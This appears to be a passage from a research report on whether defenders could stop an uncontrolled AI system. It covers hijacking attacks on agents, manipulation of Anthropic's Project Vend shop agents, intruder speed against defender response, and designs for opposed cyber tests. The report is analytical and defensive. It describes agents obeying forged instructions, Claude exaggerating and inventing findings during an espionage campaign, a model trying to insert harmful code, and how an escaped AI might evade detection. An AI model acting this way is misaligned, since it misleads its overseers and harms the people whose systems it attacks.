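| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93% | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon was by far the most robust target, but a copy of itself could still hijack it in a third of the scenarios. The best of the weaker attackers, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, succeeded in about 3% of scenarios within 150 attempts. People trying to hijack an uncontrolled AI system might therefore need an attacking model about as capable as the system itself.

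Other figures from 2026 vary widely with the setting. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in one coding test. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed to resist about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into a chat and 3.77% of those hidden in outside content. Willison (2026) describes an AI assistant that withstood 6,000 public attempts, but he warns that a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed.

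Developers also put separate filters around their models, which can greatly reduce hijacking. VentureBeat reports that an Anthropic browser agent was hijacked at a rate of 31.5% without added safeguards and 0.5% with them. An agent that had escaped to other computers would probably leave such filters behind, so the rates without safeguards are more relevant to loss of control.

### Project Vend

Participants in the hijacking competition had to succeed within a single turn, whereas customers in Project Vend could keep talking to the agent for weeks. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, put a Claude model nicknamed Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Nearly all of the customers were Anthropic employees.

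The first version ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. Anthropic reports that customers talked it into handing out discount codes and giving away goods, including a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because 99% of customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also lost money without anyone's encouragement, by pricing metal cubes below cost and passing up $100 for soft drinks it could have bought for $15. It did refuse requests for sensitive items and for instructions on making harmful substances.

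For the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, gave it better business software and told it to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. It also added a supervising agent, a "CEO" named Seymour Cash. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The company credits much of this to the fixed procedures and very little to the supervisor. Discounts fell by about 80% after the CEO was added, but refunds tripled, and the CEO approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. The CEO ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

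Some of the improvement may have come from weaker opposition, because employees had grown tired of pressing for deals. Those who tried something new could still fool the agents. One told Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the CEO. Claudius accepted the claim, mistook what the vote was for, and announced that a human employee now ran the business.

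Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try, starting with the older version on Sonnet 3.7. According to Joanna Stern's account, which To Vima reprinted, Claudius followed its rules while only a few people were talking to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One persuaded it, over more than 140 messages, to declare a day of free goods, and another invented a company rule that required it to stop charging. Claudius also approved purchases of a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

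After a week, Anthropic switched to a version with Sonnet 4.5 and the supervising CEO, which refused price cuts for a while. Then the reporter behind the first free day came back with forged documents saying that the company's board had suspended the CEO's authority and all profit-making sales. Claudius passed this on to the CEO, and after the two agents discussed it, the CEO gave in and everything was free again.

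The newer version had a harder test because the journalists had already practised on the old one for a week. The supervisor may also have failed because the shop agents only discussed the forgery with each other, which gave them no new evidence. The student who began to doubt his warning about Mythos 5's code, by contrast, settled the question by running the code. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggest that the long conversations may also have filled the model's working memory and made it lose track of its goals. They add that this model had fewer guardrails than Anthropic's public models.

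An AI-run shop can lose money without anyone manipulating it. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a September report on a later shop that was also losing money fast but had no customers to manipulate it.

### Would an uncontrolled agent be as easy to mislead?

Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's mistakes came from its training to be helpful, which led it to do business as an obliging friend would. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by giving the same shop to a less obliging model. An agent that regarded people as opponents would have much less reason to grant them favours, so Claudius's generosity is weak evidence that people could talk such an agent out of its plans.

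The hijacking results probably carry over better, because they don't depend on the agent being kind to strangers. The hijacked agents treated an outsider's text as an instruction to follow, and hostility to people would not by itself prevent that. An uncontrolled agent would still have to read web pages, error messages and notes from other agents, and decide which to believe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated through an improvised message board, and a defender who had found the board and could write to it might have posed as one of the agents. Agents may even fall for tricks by people they know to be opponents, as Claude agents apparently did when the red team misled them at the 2026 western cyber defence final.

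However, developers are training their models to resist hijacking, and a model that escaped would keep that training. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on an outside hijacking benchmark from Gray Swan. The same model tried to get harmful code into a stranger's project during AISI's test. Its resistance to outsiders' instructions did not prevent this, and could have made the model harder to mislead if anyone had tried.

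Defenders could rehearse on a copy of the model, as the Go researchers did, but an attack that worked in rehearsal might fail against the real system. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same model in the same scenario, many failed the second time. For the Claude and GPT models, the repeat success rate was 50% or more. A rehearsed attack would probably succeed less often against an agent in the middle of some other task, since the people who wrote it could not see exactly what the agent had been reading.

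## Speed: when faster decisions beat human responders

Participants in Gray Swan's competition could take as long as they liked to write each attack, but people who found an uncontrolled AI system in their network would have to work out what it was doing and stop it before it finished. An agent no better at hacking than a human intruder might still succeed because it worked faster. How much speed would help depends on how the defenders notice intruders and how long they take to act.

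### Boyd's decision cycle

Much of the thinking about speed in conflict goes back to John Boyd, an American fighter pilot in the Korean War who became a military theorist. Boyd described fighting as a repeating cycle, called the OODA loop, of observing, orienting (making sense of what one has observed), deciding and acting. In his diagram, *Boyd's OODA Loop*, orientation draws on culture, past experience and new information, and it guides both what a side looks for and how it acts.

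Tempo is how quickly a side observes, decides and acts compared with its opponent. In theory, the side with the higher tempo keeps changing the situation before the other can respond. This is supposed to disorient the slower side and make it panic, as Robinson explains in *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*. Robinson cites the historian Martin van Creveld, who compared the loser to a chess player who gets fewer moves than the opponent.

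Robinson, a critic of the theory, questions the Korean War evidence for it. Cavanaugh (2021), in *The Weakness of OODA*, calls the loop a good idea that people apply too widely. Cavanaugh argues that speed is only one part of strategy and that people who aim for it stop considering other options. In computer security, TaoSecurity's *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed* (2015) complains that companies invoking Boyd fixate on speed. This neglects orientation, and a side that has misunderstood its opponent gains little by acting on the mistake sooner.

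### A race between intruder and defenders

The security writer Winn Schwartau reduced the contest to a comparison of three times:

$$P > D + R$$

Here $P$ is how long the defences delay an intruder, $D$ is how long the defenders take to detect the attack, and $R$ is how long they take to respond. The defenders win if $P > D + R$. In Schwartau's example, a jewellery shop's alarm and the police together take 121 seconds, so robbers who leave after 120 seconds get away. Glass that delayed the robbers by a few minutes would protect the shop even if the police came no faster.

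Good detection is not enough if nobody is ready to respond. *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) gives the example of an Ethiopian Airlines co-pilot who hijacked his own flight in February 2014 and told ground control that he was heading for Geneva. Detection took almost no time, because the hijacker announced himself. But the plane landed at 6:02 a.m. without a fighter escort, because the Swiss Air Force did not start work until 8 a.m.

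### When speed improves the odds

The formula treats detection time as a fixed number, but many security systems react to particular actions, such as a failed login. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as AISI's The Last Ones range does, and each step has an independent 5% chance of raising an alarm. AISI did not measure this chance, so the 5% is only an illustration. The chance of finishing unnoticed is

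$$0.95^{32} \approx 0.19$$

or about 19%, however fast the intruder takes the steps. At 2% per step, the chance is about 52%. Against this kind of detection, an intruder benefits from being quieter or taking fewer steps, but not from hurrying.

Speed does help when the risk of detection grows with time, for example because staff periodically review the logs. Suppose the intruder has a 5% chance of being caught each hour. An attack that takes 20 hours, AISI's estimate for a human expert on The Last Ones, would escape notice about 36% of the time, and a two-hour attack about 90% of the time. If each step also carries the 5% chance of setting off an alarm, those figures fall to 7% and 17%, and even an instantaneous attack would escape only 19% of the time.

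An intruder can also win after setting off an alarm if it finishes before the defenders act. The next table shows the intruder's chance of finishing before a lockout if each of the 32 steps again has a 5% chance of raising an alarm, and the first alarm always leads to a complete lockout after a fixed delay.

| Length of attack | 5-minute response | 1-hour response | 1-day response |
|---|---|---|---|
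| 20 hours | 20% | 21% | 100% |
| 5 hours 20 minutes | 20% | 26% | 100% |
| 64 minutes | 23% | 90% | 100% |

The attacker's speed matters a great deal when responders take an hour to act. It doesn't matter when they take a day, because even the slowest attack finishes in time. It matters little when they take five minutes, because even the fastest intruder can complete only two more steps after an alarm.

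Real defences are less reliable than this. Staff may dismiss an alarm, as OpenAI's did on June 27, or lock an intruder out but leave it another way in. Still, the table shows that speed helps an attacker most when the attack takes about as long as the defenders take to respond.

### How fast intruders move

The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to spread from the first system it accesses to another. Criminal groups averaged 29 minutes in 2025. CrowdStrike calls that a 65% increase in speed since 2024, which implies a 2024 average of about 48 minutes. The fastest breakout it saw took 27 seconds.

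Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) covers more than 750 major incidents and reports that attackers in the fastest cases stole data within 72 minutes of getting in. KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) specifies that these were the fastest quarter of intrusions, and that the figure was 285 minutes a year earlier.

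Both companies give AI some of the credit. Microsoft goes further, reporting in its October 2026 threat report that AI had cut some stages of an attack from days to minutes, though without introducing new methods (Coker, 2026, in *Microsoft*). These companies sell defences, so they have an interest in emphasising the threat.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, is more cautious. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to another group. The median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A more ordinary explanation than AI is that the first group now often installs the second group's software during the original break-in. Such hand-offs occurred in only 9% of Mandiant's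 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

Better evidence about AI comes from individual break-ins in which investigators found signs of an AI model at work:

- In November 2025, an intruder went from stolen credentials to administrator control of a company's cloud account in eight minutes. Brucato and Clark (2026), in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, infer from the code and the errors that the intruder used a language model throughout.
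- In May 2026, an AI agent copied a company's internal database less than an hour after breaking in. Sysdig (2026), the cloud security company that recorded both intrusions, says the last stage took under two minutes.
- Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours*, reports a case from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 in which agents helped an attacker do weeks of intrusion work in under ten hours.

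Companies tend to publicise their most striking cases, so these three are unlikely to be typical. People can also be very fast. In its August threat-hunting report, CrowdStrike (2026) describes a criminal group that relies on deceptive phone calls and once stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account. CrowdStrike does not attribute that speed to AI. AI's advantage may be greater in long attacks, where people would have to stop to think or sleep.

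Strong protection still slows AI down, since even GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours on Zero Energy.

### How long organisations take to respond

Most organisations take much longer than that to notice an intruder. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases and otherwise learned of it from someone else.

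IBM's annual study of breached organisations gives much longer times. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) puts the average at 247 days, with 183 to identify the breach and 64 to contain it. The difference from Mandiant's figure is partly statistical, because a few breaches that last for years raise an average much more than a median. The two companies also studied different organisations. Detection was slow in earlier years too. Farhang and Grossklags found an average of 198 days in 150 public incidents up to 2016, with only about a third discovered within 60 days.

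One reason for the delays is that defenders often have the evidence but don't put it together. Palo Alto Networks found that staff had to combine data from several disconnected systems during an attack, and that many organisations run 50 or more security products. AI could help a lot with combining this evidence, as it did when Hugging Face's staff analysed the July intrusion.

With detection this slow, most organisations are in the last column of the table above. A human intruder who needs a few days already has enough time, so an AI that needs an hour gains little from its speed. Speed would matter more against organisations that respond within hours, which presumably include many of the best prepared to contain an AI system.

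How much speed helps also depends on what the intruder wants. Mandiant found that criminals seeking a quick payment were moving faster, while spies focused on staying hidden. The median espionage intrusion went undetected for 122 days, and one espionage tool stayed in place for nearly 400 days. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, so they may not be able to find out how such long-term intruders got in.

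An AI system trying to remain outside human control might break into computer systems within minutes, but it would then need computers to run on for months, and defenders could find it at any point. Acting faster would not shorten the time it had to stay hidden.

### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers using AI's speed against many organisations at once. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it identifies as sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

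The human operators chose the targets and misled Claude into believing it was helping with defensive security tests. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. It worked on several targets in parallel and, at its busiest, carried out several operations per second. In one example, which involved finding and exploiting a weakness, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and the operator for 2 to 10 minutes. In a second example, which involved stealing data, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes.

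People still made the most important decisions, approving the move from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of data to take. These approvals took little work but could have caused long delays if Claude finished a step while the operators were asleep or busy. Anthropic does not say how long Claude had to wait. An agent acting on its own would not need approval, so it could move faster than this campaign did.

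Claude's mistakes also slowed the campaign. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Orientation was the weak part of this decision cycle, because Claude acted several times a second but its account of what it had achieved was not always accurate. The obstacle is probably smaller now, since the GPT-6 models completed all of Zero Energy without anyone checking their work.

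Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. It does not report that any target noticed the intruders first. Over the next ten days, it investigated the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

Ten days is very slow compared with several operations per second. But each ban stopped an account regardless of how fast it had been operating, because the attackers depended on a model that Anthropic controlled. Anthropic could not have cut off access to an open-weight model, or to a copy of Claude running on stolen computers. It also sees only the use of its own models, so it could not tell whether the group continued with a different one.

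### Defenders can automate too

Automated defences can already act within minutes or seconds. Microsoft (2025) reports that defenders stopped a ransomware attack with potential global impact in under two minutes. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Attacks Surge as Microsoft Process 100 Trillion Signals Daily*, Microsoft's AI defences have cut response times from hours to seconds. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested AI defenders that locked down small networks within minutes.

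The benefit looks more modest among the organisations in IBM's study. Alston Privacy reports that organisations that used AI and automation heavily in security identified and contained breaches about 65 days faster than those that used none. Taking 65 days off the overall average of 247 would still leave six months. Some of the difference may reflect better management, since organisations that invest in automation probably take security more seriously.

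IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that half of the 602 breached organisations already used AI agents to help hunt for, respond to or contain threats. Only 18% used agents to look for and manage vulnerabilities, work that would make intrusion harder before response speed mattered.

The spread of AI agents also makes intruders harder to spot. CrowdStrike found that AI agents now trigger 2.5 times as many possible signs of a threat as manual activity. Most of these agents are presumably doing legitimate work, so a defender who shut down every fast-moving program would disrupt much of the business. According to Coker, Microsoft's view in October was that attackers had benefited from AI first and defenders needed to catch up.

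### Fast attacks are often noisy

The intruder in the eight-minute attack made many mistakes that a defender could have noticed. It tried to enter accounts that did not belong to the victim, including two whose numbers were the digits in ascending and descending order. It guessed at administrator roles and failed, and it tried five times to start a type of machine that was not available. Brucato and Clark recommend monitoring for this kind of rapid, widespread probing. But the intruder gained administrator control in eight minutes, so an alert would have helped only if a person or program had acted on it almost immediately.

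Whether noise cancels out the benefit of speed depends on how quickly defenders respond. Suppose two intruders attempt the same 32 steps as before. The quiet one takes 20 hours, with a 2% chance of raising an alarm at each step, while the noisy one takes 64 minutes, with a 20% chance at each step. If defenders take an hour to lock an intruder out after an alarm, the noisy one finishes 64% of the time and the quiet one 55%. If they take five minutes, the quiet one still finishes 53% of the time, but the noisy one almost never does.

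Automation could therefore make speed a disadvantage for an intruder, provided the alarms are accurate enough to act on automatically. It would help much less against a patient intruder that rarely triggers an alarm. An AI system could also work slowly until it was ready, then speed up once defenders noticed it.

### Quick and slow human responses

People can revoke an account, disconnect a network or cut the power within seconds, but deciding to do so usually takes longer, as it did at OpenAI on July 19. Organisations can shorten this delay by deciding beforehand who may shut a system down and keeping that person on call. Hugging Face made a similar change after its weekend intrusion.

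Cutting power to a machine stops the AI running on it, however fast the AI is. Speed would matter most before the shutdown, while the AI could still copy itself to other machines. If it did, defenders would have to find every copy, which might take weeks even if their first response took only minutes.

Recovery can also be slow. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now attack backups and the systems that manage accounts and virtual machines, so victims must either pay the ransom or rebuild. After an intrusion by an uncontrolled AI system, staff would also have to work out which machines, accounts and backups they could still trust. New laws, court orders and agreements with foreign governments could take months or years, and an AI system could do a lot in that time.

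But many of these processes would also be slow for the AI system. It could write a persuasive message in seconds and still have to wait for someone to read and answer it, as the Mythos 5 agent had to wait for a maintainer to approve its code. Buying computers, winning over an official or negotiating with a government would involve similar waits. Speed would still help the AI system somewhat, because it could plan while it waited or approach many people at once.

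## Measuring skill against an opponent who adapts

An AI attacker's success rate depends on the defender it faces. An intruder who beats a defender who takes a day to respond may lose to one who responds in five minutes. Claude Code did far worse against Zheng and Zhu's strongest defender than against their weakest, so neither result alone is a measure of its skill.

An evaluator could freeze one defender and test every attacker against it. Scores would then be comparable from year to year, but developers could practise against the frozen defender until they knew its habits, and the test would then be little better than a static environment. A defender who keeps adapting avoids that problem but makes scores hard to compare. If attackers succeed half the time in both 2026 and 2027, both sides may have improved a lot or not at all.

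### Paired runs

One design runs the same attacker on the same network with and without a defender, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did. The network is equally difficult in both conditions, so any difference larger than chance is due to the defender. The result applies only to that attacker and that defender. The attacker also has to do well unopposed, because a defender's effect can't be measured on an agent that fails without one. Zero Energy would be a good place to start, since the Astra models solved it in every completed run.

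Paired designs need more runs than most studies have used. Suppose an agent succeeds in all 12 undefended runs and in six of 12 defended ones. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 1% of the time. If the agent instead succeeds in nine defended runs, chance would produce a gap that large about 22% of the time, so researchers could easily miss the effect of a defender who stops a quarter of attacks.

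The runs also have to be independent. Balassone and colleagues treated 46 team results from 23 attack-defence matches as separate, and argued that ignoring the pairing made their test stricter. That is right if an easy machine makes both attack and defence easier. But one team's successful fix also stops its rival's attack, which has the opposite effect on the test, so it may have been too lenient. The machines also varied in difficulty, and the study did not control for this.

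### Tournaments and Elo ratings

A tournament matches many players against each other and converts the results into ratings. The best-known system is Elo, which comes from chess. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A 200-point lead raises that to 76%, and a 400-point lead raises it to 91%. After each game, the winner gains points in proportion to how unexpected the win was. With a common setting, a player gains 16 points for beating an equal and about three for beating someone rated 400 points lower.

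The Elo formula assumes that odds multiply. If A beats B two games to one, and B beats C two games to one, then A should beat C four games to one. Rock, paper, scissors breaks this assumption. If one player always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors, each beats one rival every time and loses to the other every time, so all three end up with the same rating. Elo then predicts an even contest in every pairing, although every result is certain.

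This also happens between real programs. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, examined two versions of the Go program AlphaGo, one using its value network and one its policy network, together with a third program, Zen. Each beat one of the others and lost to the other:

| Pairing | First player's actual win rate | Elo's prediction | Extended Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
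| AlphaGo (value) against AlphaGo (policy) | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo (policy) against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against AlphaGo (value) | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues devised an extended version that supplements each player's strength rating with numbers describing its style, and this version predicted the right favourite in all three.

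Ratings also depend on who else enters. If a second scissors player joins the trio, rock gets an extra opponent it always beats and paper gets one it always loses to. If every pair plays the same number of games, rock's rating rises to about 180 points above paper's. Elo then gives rock a 74% chance of beating paper, even though rock always loses to paper. A league of AI attackers and defenders could easily have this problem, because many entrants would be slight variants of the same few models.

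Balduzzi and colleagues propose a remedy called Nash averaging. It finds the mixture of players that no other mixture can beat on average, then rates each player by how well it does against that mixture. Copies of a player share that player's weight in the mixture, so adding copies doesn't change the ratings. The method can weight tasks as well as opponents. When the researchers used it to rescore 20 players on 54 Atari games, the human tied with the best programs, which had supposedly surpassed people. They suggest that the usual set included too many games that suited the programs.

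Nash averaging has drawbacks. A small change in the results can sharply change how much weight each opponent gets, and the evaluator no longer chooses which opponents count most. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* also warns that the method cannot make up for a poor selection of players. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) reports some counter-intuitive effects of Nash averaging and adds that copies of an agent can still distort the extended Elo ratings. For a test of AI attackers, publishing the full table of who beat whom seems safer than relying on any single number.

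### Do cycles disappear among strong players?

Ratings would be more trustworthy if cycles like rock-paper-scissors occurred only among weak players. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that this is roughly true of the games people enjoy. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height is overall strength and width is the number of cycles at that strength. The worst strategies form the narrow tip at the bottom. The middle contains many styles that beat some rivals and lose to others, but few styles remain near the top, where results depend mostly on skill.

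They prove that the middle can be extremely wide. Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies in which each strategy beats the one before it and the first beats the last. In the proof, the players use their early moves as a code to identify themselves, then play to win or lose by following a table that sets the result for each pair in advance. The researchers acknowledge that nobody trying to win would play like this, so the proof shows that long cycles exist but not that players will meet them.

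The evidence for the shape as a whole is experimental. Czarnecki and colleagues studied nine games and found the spinning-top shape in all of them. For most of the games they sampled about 1,000 strategies, mainly by varying how far a search program looked ahead. Such programs may not play like people. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) cites earlier work in which a chess engine imitated human style poorly even when limited to human strength. But *JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in human games of Chinese chess, with the most cycles at middling ratings.

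There are two reasons to doubt that this carries over to conflicts with AI systems. First, some games don't have this shape. In Blotto, players divide a fixed force among several battlefields, and the better they get, the more strategies they have to mix. Defending a network looks similar, since a security team divides limited attention among many machines and an intruder chooses which to attack.

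The second is that a high win rate does not prove that a player is near the top. KataGo, for example, lost to a program that a novice could beat. Czarnecki and colleagues note that training can produce very exploitable players, citing the weaknesses people found in OpenAI Five.

### Searching for the worst opponent

Searching for the opponent most likely to beat a particular player can reveal weaknesses that ratings don't show, as it did with the Go program KataGo. If the search finds no weakness, a better search still might.

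Cost is the main obstacle to measuring skill against an adaptive opponent on realistic cyber ranges. The attacker trained against KataGo needed about a million practice games. At the median cost per run, a million GPT-6.2 Astra runs on Zero Energy would cost $168 million, excluding the defender. A cheaper approach is to have AI agents or people make a few hundred attempts and share notes, as Kurakin and colleagues did with prompt injection.

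A defender that reliably beats an AI attacker after hundreds of practice runs shows that somebody could stop it, but most organisations would face the attacker without any practice.

### Exercises with human defenders

Human defenders make a test much more realistic and much more expensive. If five people defended Zero Energy during 12 attacks, each lasting the median 15.4 hours, they would work 924 hours in total, including some at night. At an assumed $100 an hour, their work would cost about $92,000, compared with about $2,000 for the model.

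Defenders also learn from each attack. By the twelfth, they would know the network and probably the agent's habits, so that result would not measure the same thing as the first. Using a new team each time would solve this but require 60 experts instead of five. Evaluators could instead keep the same team and report the results in order, as a learning curve.

The evaluator has to describe the defenders too. Readers learn little from a report that an agent beat "a security team" unless it also gives the team's experience, staffing, tools and use of AI. The report should also cover what the defenders knew, because people who know that an attack is coming are more alert than ordinary staff, who may go months without seeing a serious intruder.

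### What 12 successes in 12 runs can support

Most of the results so far come from a handful of runs. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy 12 times out of 12, which sounds like near-certainty. To find how low its true success rate $p$ could plausibly be, ask what rate would produce 12 straight successes only 5% of the time:

$$p^{12} = 0.05, \qquad p = 0.05^{1/12} \approx 0.78$$

The one-sided 95% lower bound is therefore only about 78%. An agent that fails more than one time in five could have produced this record. Raising the bound to 95% would take 59 straight successes, and raising it to 99% would take 299.

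By the same arithmetic, if defenders stopped all 12 attacks, the attacker's true success rate could still be as high as 22%. At that rate, an attacker making ten more independent attempts would get through at least once about 92% of the time. Defenders of a real network may have to stop every attempt, so evaluators need many more runs to show that a defence is reliable than to show that an attack is possible.

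Small samples also make it hard to tell which model is better. In AISI's tests, the later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 37% of the time.

These calculations don't account for variation between networks or defenders. Running a test 299 times on Zero Energy would give a precise success rate for that network only, so a dozen runs on each of several networks would be more useful.

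### A specification for an opposed test

A good test would combine the designs, with an undefended run as the baseline:

1. People defend the network around the clock with their usual automated tools. Some sessions contain no attack, and the defenders lose points for false alarms and for outages they cause. Otherwise they could win by treating everything as hostile or by unplugging the machines.
2. Detection has consequences. Defenders can investigate, change the network and evict the attacker, and the attacker also loses points for each alert that a person confirms. The evaluator establishes what happened from the machines' own records, as in Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier*, a 2026 index that scores attacking models on observed actions instead of the models' claims.
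3. The same two sides meet for several rounds, perhaps five. Both study the records between rounds, and the agent can keep notes. A new defending team then plays the last round. If the agent's improvement carries over to that team, it has probably learned something more general than its first opponents' habits.
4. A human team attacks the same network with the same goal, starting access and time limit. The defenders aren't told which attacker they face, although an AI's speed might give it away.

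The human attackers are especially important because they give the agent's score a fixed reference. If a weak defence lets the agent succeed 80% of the time, the human team will probably do well too, so the gap between their success rates is a better measure of the agent's skill than the 80%. The gap would also be easier to compare across years than a raw success rate, provided the human teams were similar.

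Such a test would need about 60 attempts by each attacker to have a good chance of telling a 50% success rate from a 75% one. A smaller test could still be informative if it recorded more than wins and losses, such as the time until someone became suspicious and how far the attacker had got by then.

### Who is building one

AISI's plans come closest to testing agents against an opponent who adapts. In April it announced that it would add active defences to its ranges, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* later reported that the work was under way. But AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations because of the July incident with the open-source developers. It added real-time monitoring and other safeguards during the pause, and resumed most of its testing only around the start of October. The separate starting points planned for the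 next version of Zero Energy would not by themselves add an opponent.

Cloud Range and Hack The Box sell environments that could host an opposed test. *Cloud Range launches AI readiness framework for firms* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a contained environment where customers can test AI agents in security-team scenarios and cyberattacks before giving them wider responsibility. Hack The Box offers a range for measuring AI models and mixed teams of people and AI on both attack and defence, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Neither company appears to have published a test that meets the specification.

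Researchers are also testing defenders separately. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) have AI agents hunt for threats in a database of raw Windows event logs. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* points out that tests of attack alone leave out how much AI helps defenders, and this benchmark helps fill that gap. But because the intruder's actions are already recorded, the benchmark doesn't test agents against an intruder who can react to being found.

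The Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition already has much of what an opposed test needs, including networks, scoring, referees and a human red team. Anthropic has entered Claude only as a defender. Since many student teams defend at once, the organisers could have an AI agent attack half of them, chosen at random, while people attacked the rest.

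## Whether task horizon predicts performance against opponents

Opposed tests are rare and expensive, but METR has published task horizons for many models. If a model's horizon also predicted its performance against opponents, forecasters could skip most opposed tests. It plausibly does, because a model that is good at one thing is usually good at many others.

### One factor behind many scores

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single general ability to explain it. Researchers have since applied the same statistics to AI. A general capability factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in AI models' scores across many tests. In its simplest form, the model is

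$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j G_i + s_{ij}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is model $i$'s score on test $j$, rescaled so that the scores on each test have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. $G_i$ is the model's general capability on the same scale, and the loading $\lambda_j$ is how strongly scores on the test depend on it. The specific part, $s_{ij}$, covers everything else that affects the score, including luck. General capability explains a share $\lambda_j^2$ of the variation in scores on test $j$.

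If the specific parts of two tests are unrelated, the correlation between the tests is the product of their loadings on the common factor. Suppose task horizon has a loading of 0.95. If skill against opponents has a loading of 0.9, the two correlate at about 0.86, and horizon accounts for about 73% of the variation in skill against opponents. If that skill has a loading of only 0.3, the correlation is about 0.29 and horizon accounts for about 8%. Task horizon therefore predicts performance against opponents well only if skill against opponents has a high loading.

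Estimates of how much of the variation in models' scores one factor explains range from about half to 90%, partly because some researchers used more varied tests than others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, maths, science and coding. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites 65.6% from Ilić and Gignac (2024).

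Epoch AI, a research group, combines 39 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which puts models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulties on a single scale. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the largest component captures about half of the variance in the data behind the index.

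*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) reports the most encouraging result for prediction. Across 77 models and eight simple benchmarks, one component explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and three explained about 97%. A formula based on simple benchmarks, fitted only to models weaker than GPT-3.5, accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on tests of AI agents. Answering questions is quite different from working through a task over many steps, so if general capability carried over from one to the other, it might also carry over from unopposed tasks to opposed ones.

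*APTBench* (2025) is less encouraging, because it finds that general benchmarks poorly evaluate dynamic, multi-step decision-making. This may be because the models it compared had similar general scores, which left little variation to predict from.

### What the general factor leaves out

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) concluded that language models' capabilities are "not monolithic". They analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. These explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variation, respectively. The researchers' method divides the shared variation among correlated factors, so these shares aren't comparable with the 80% that Ruan and colleagues found.

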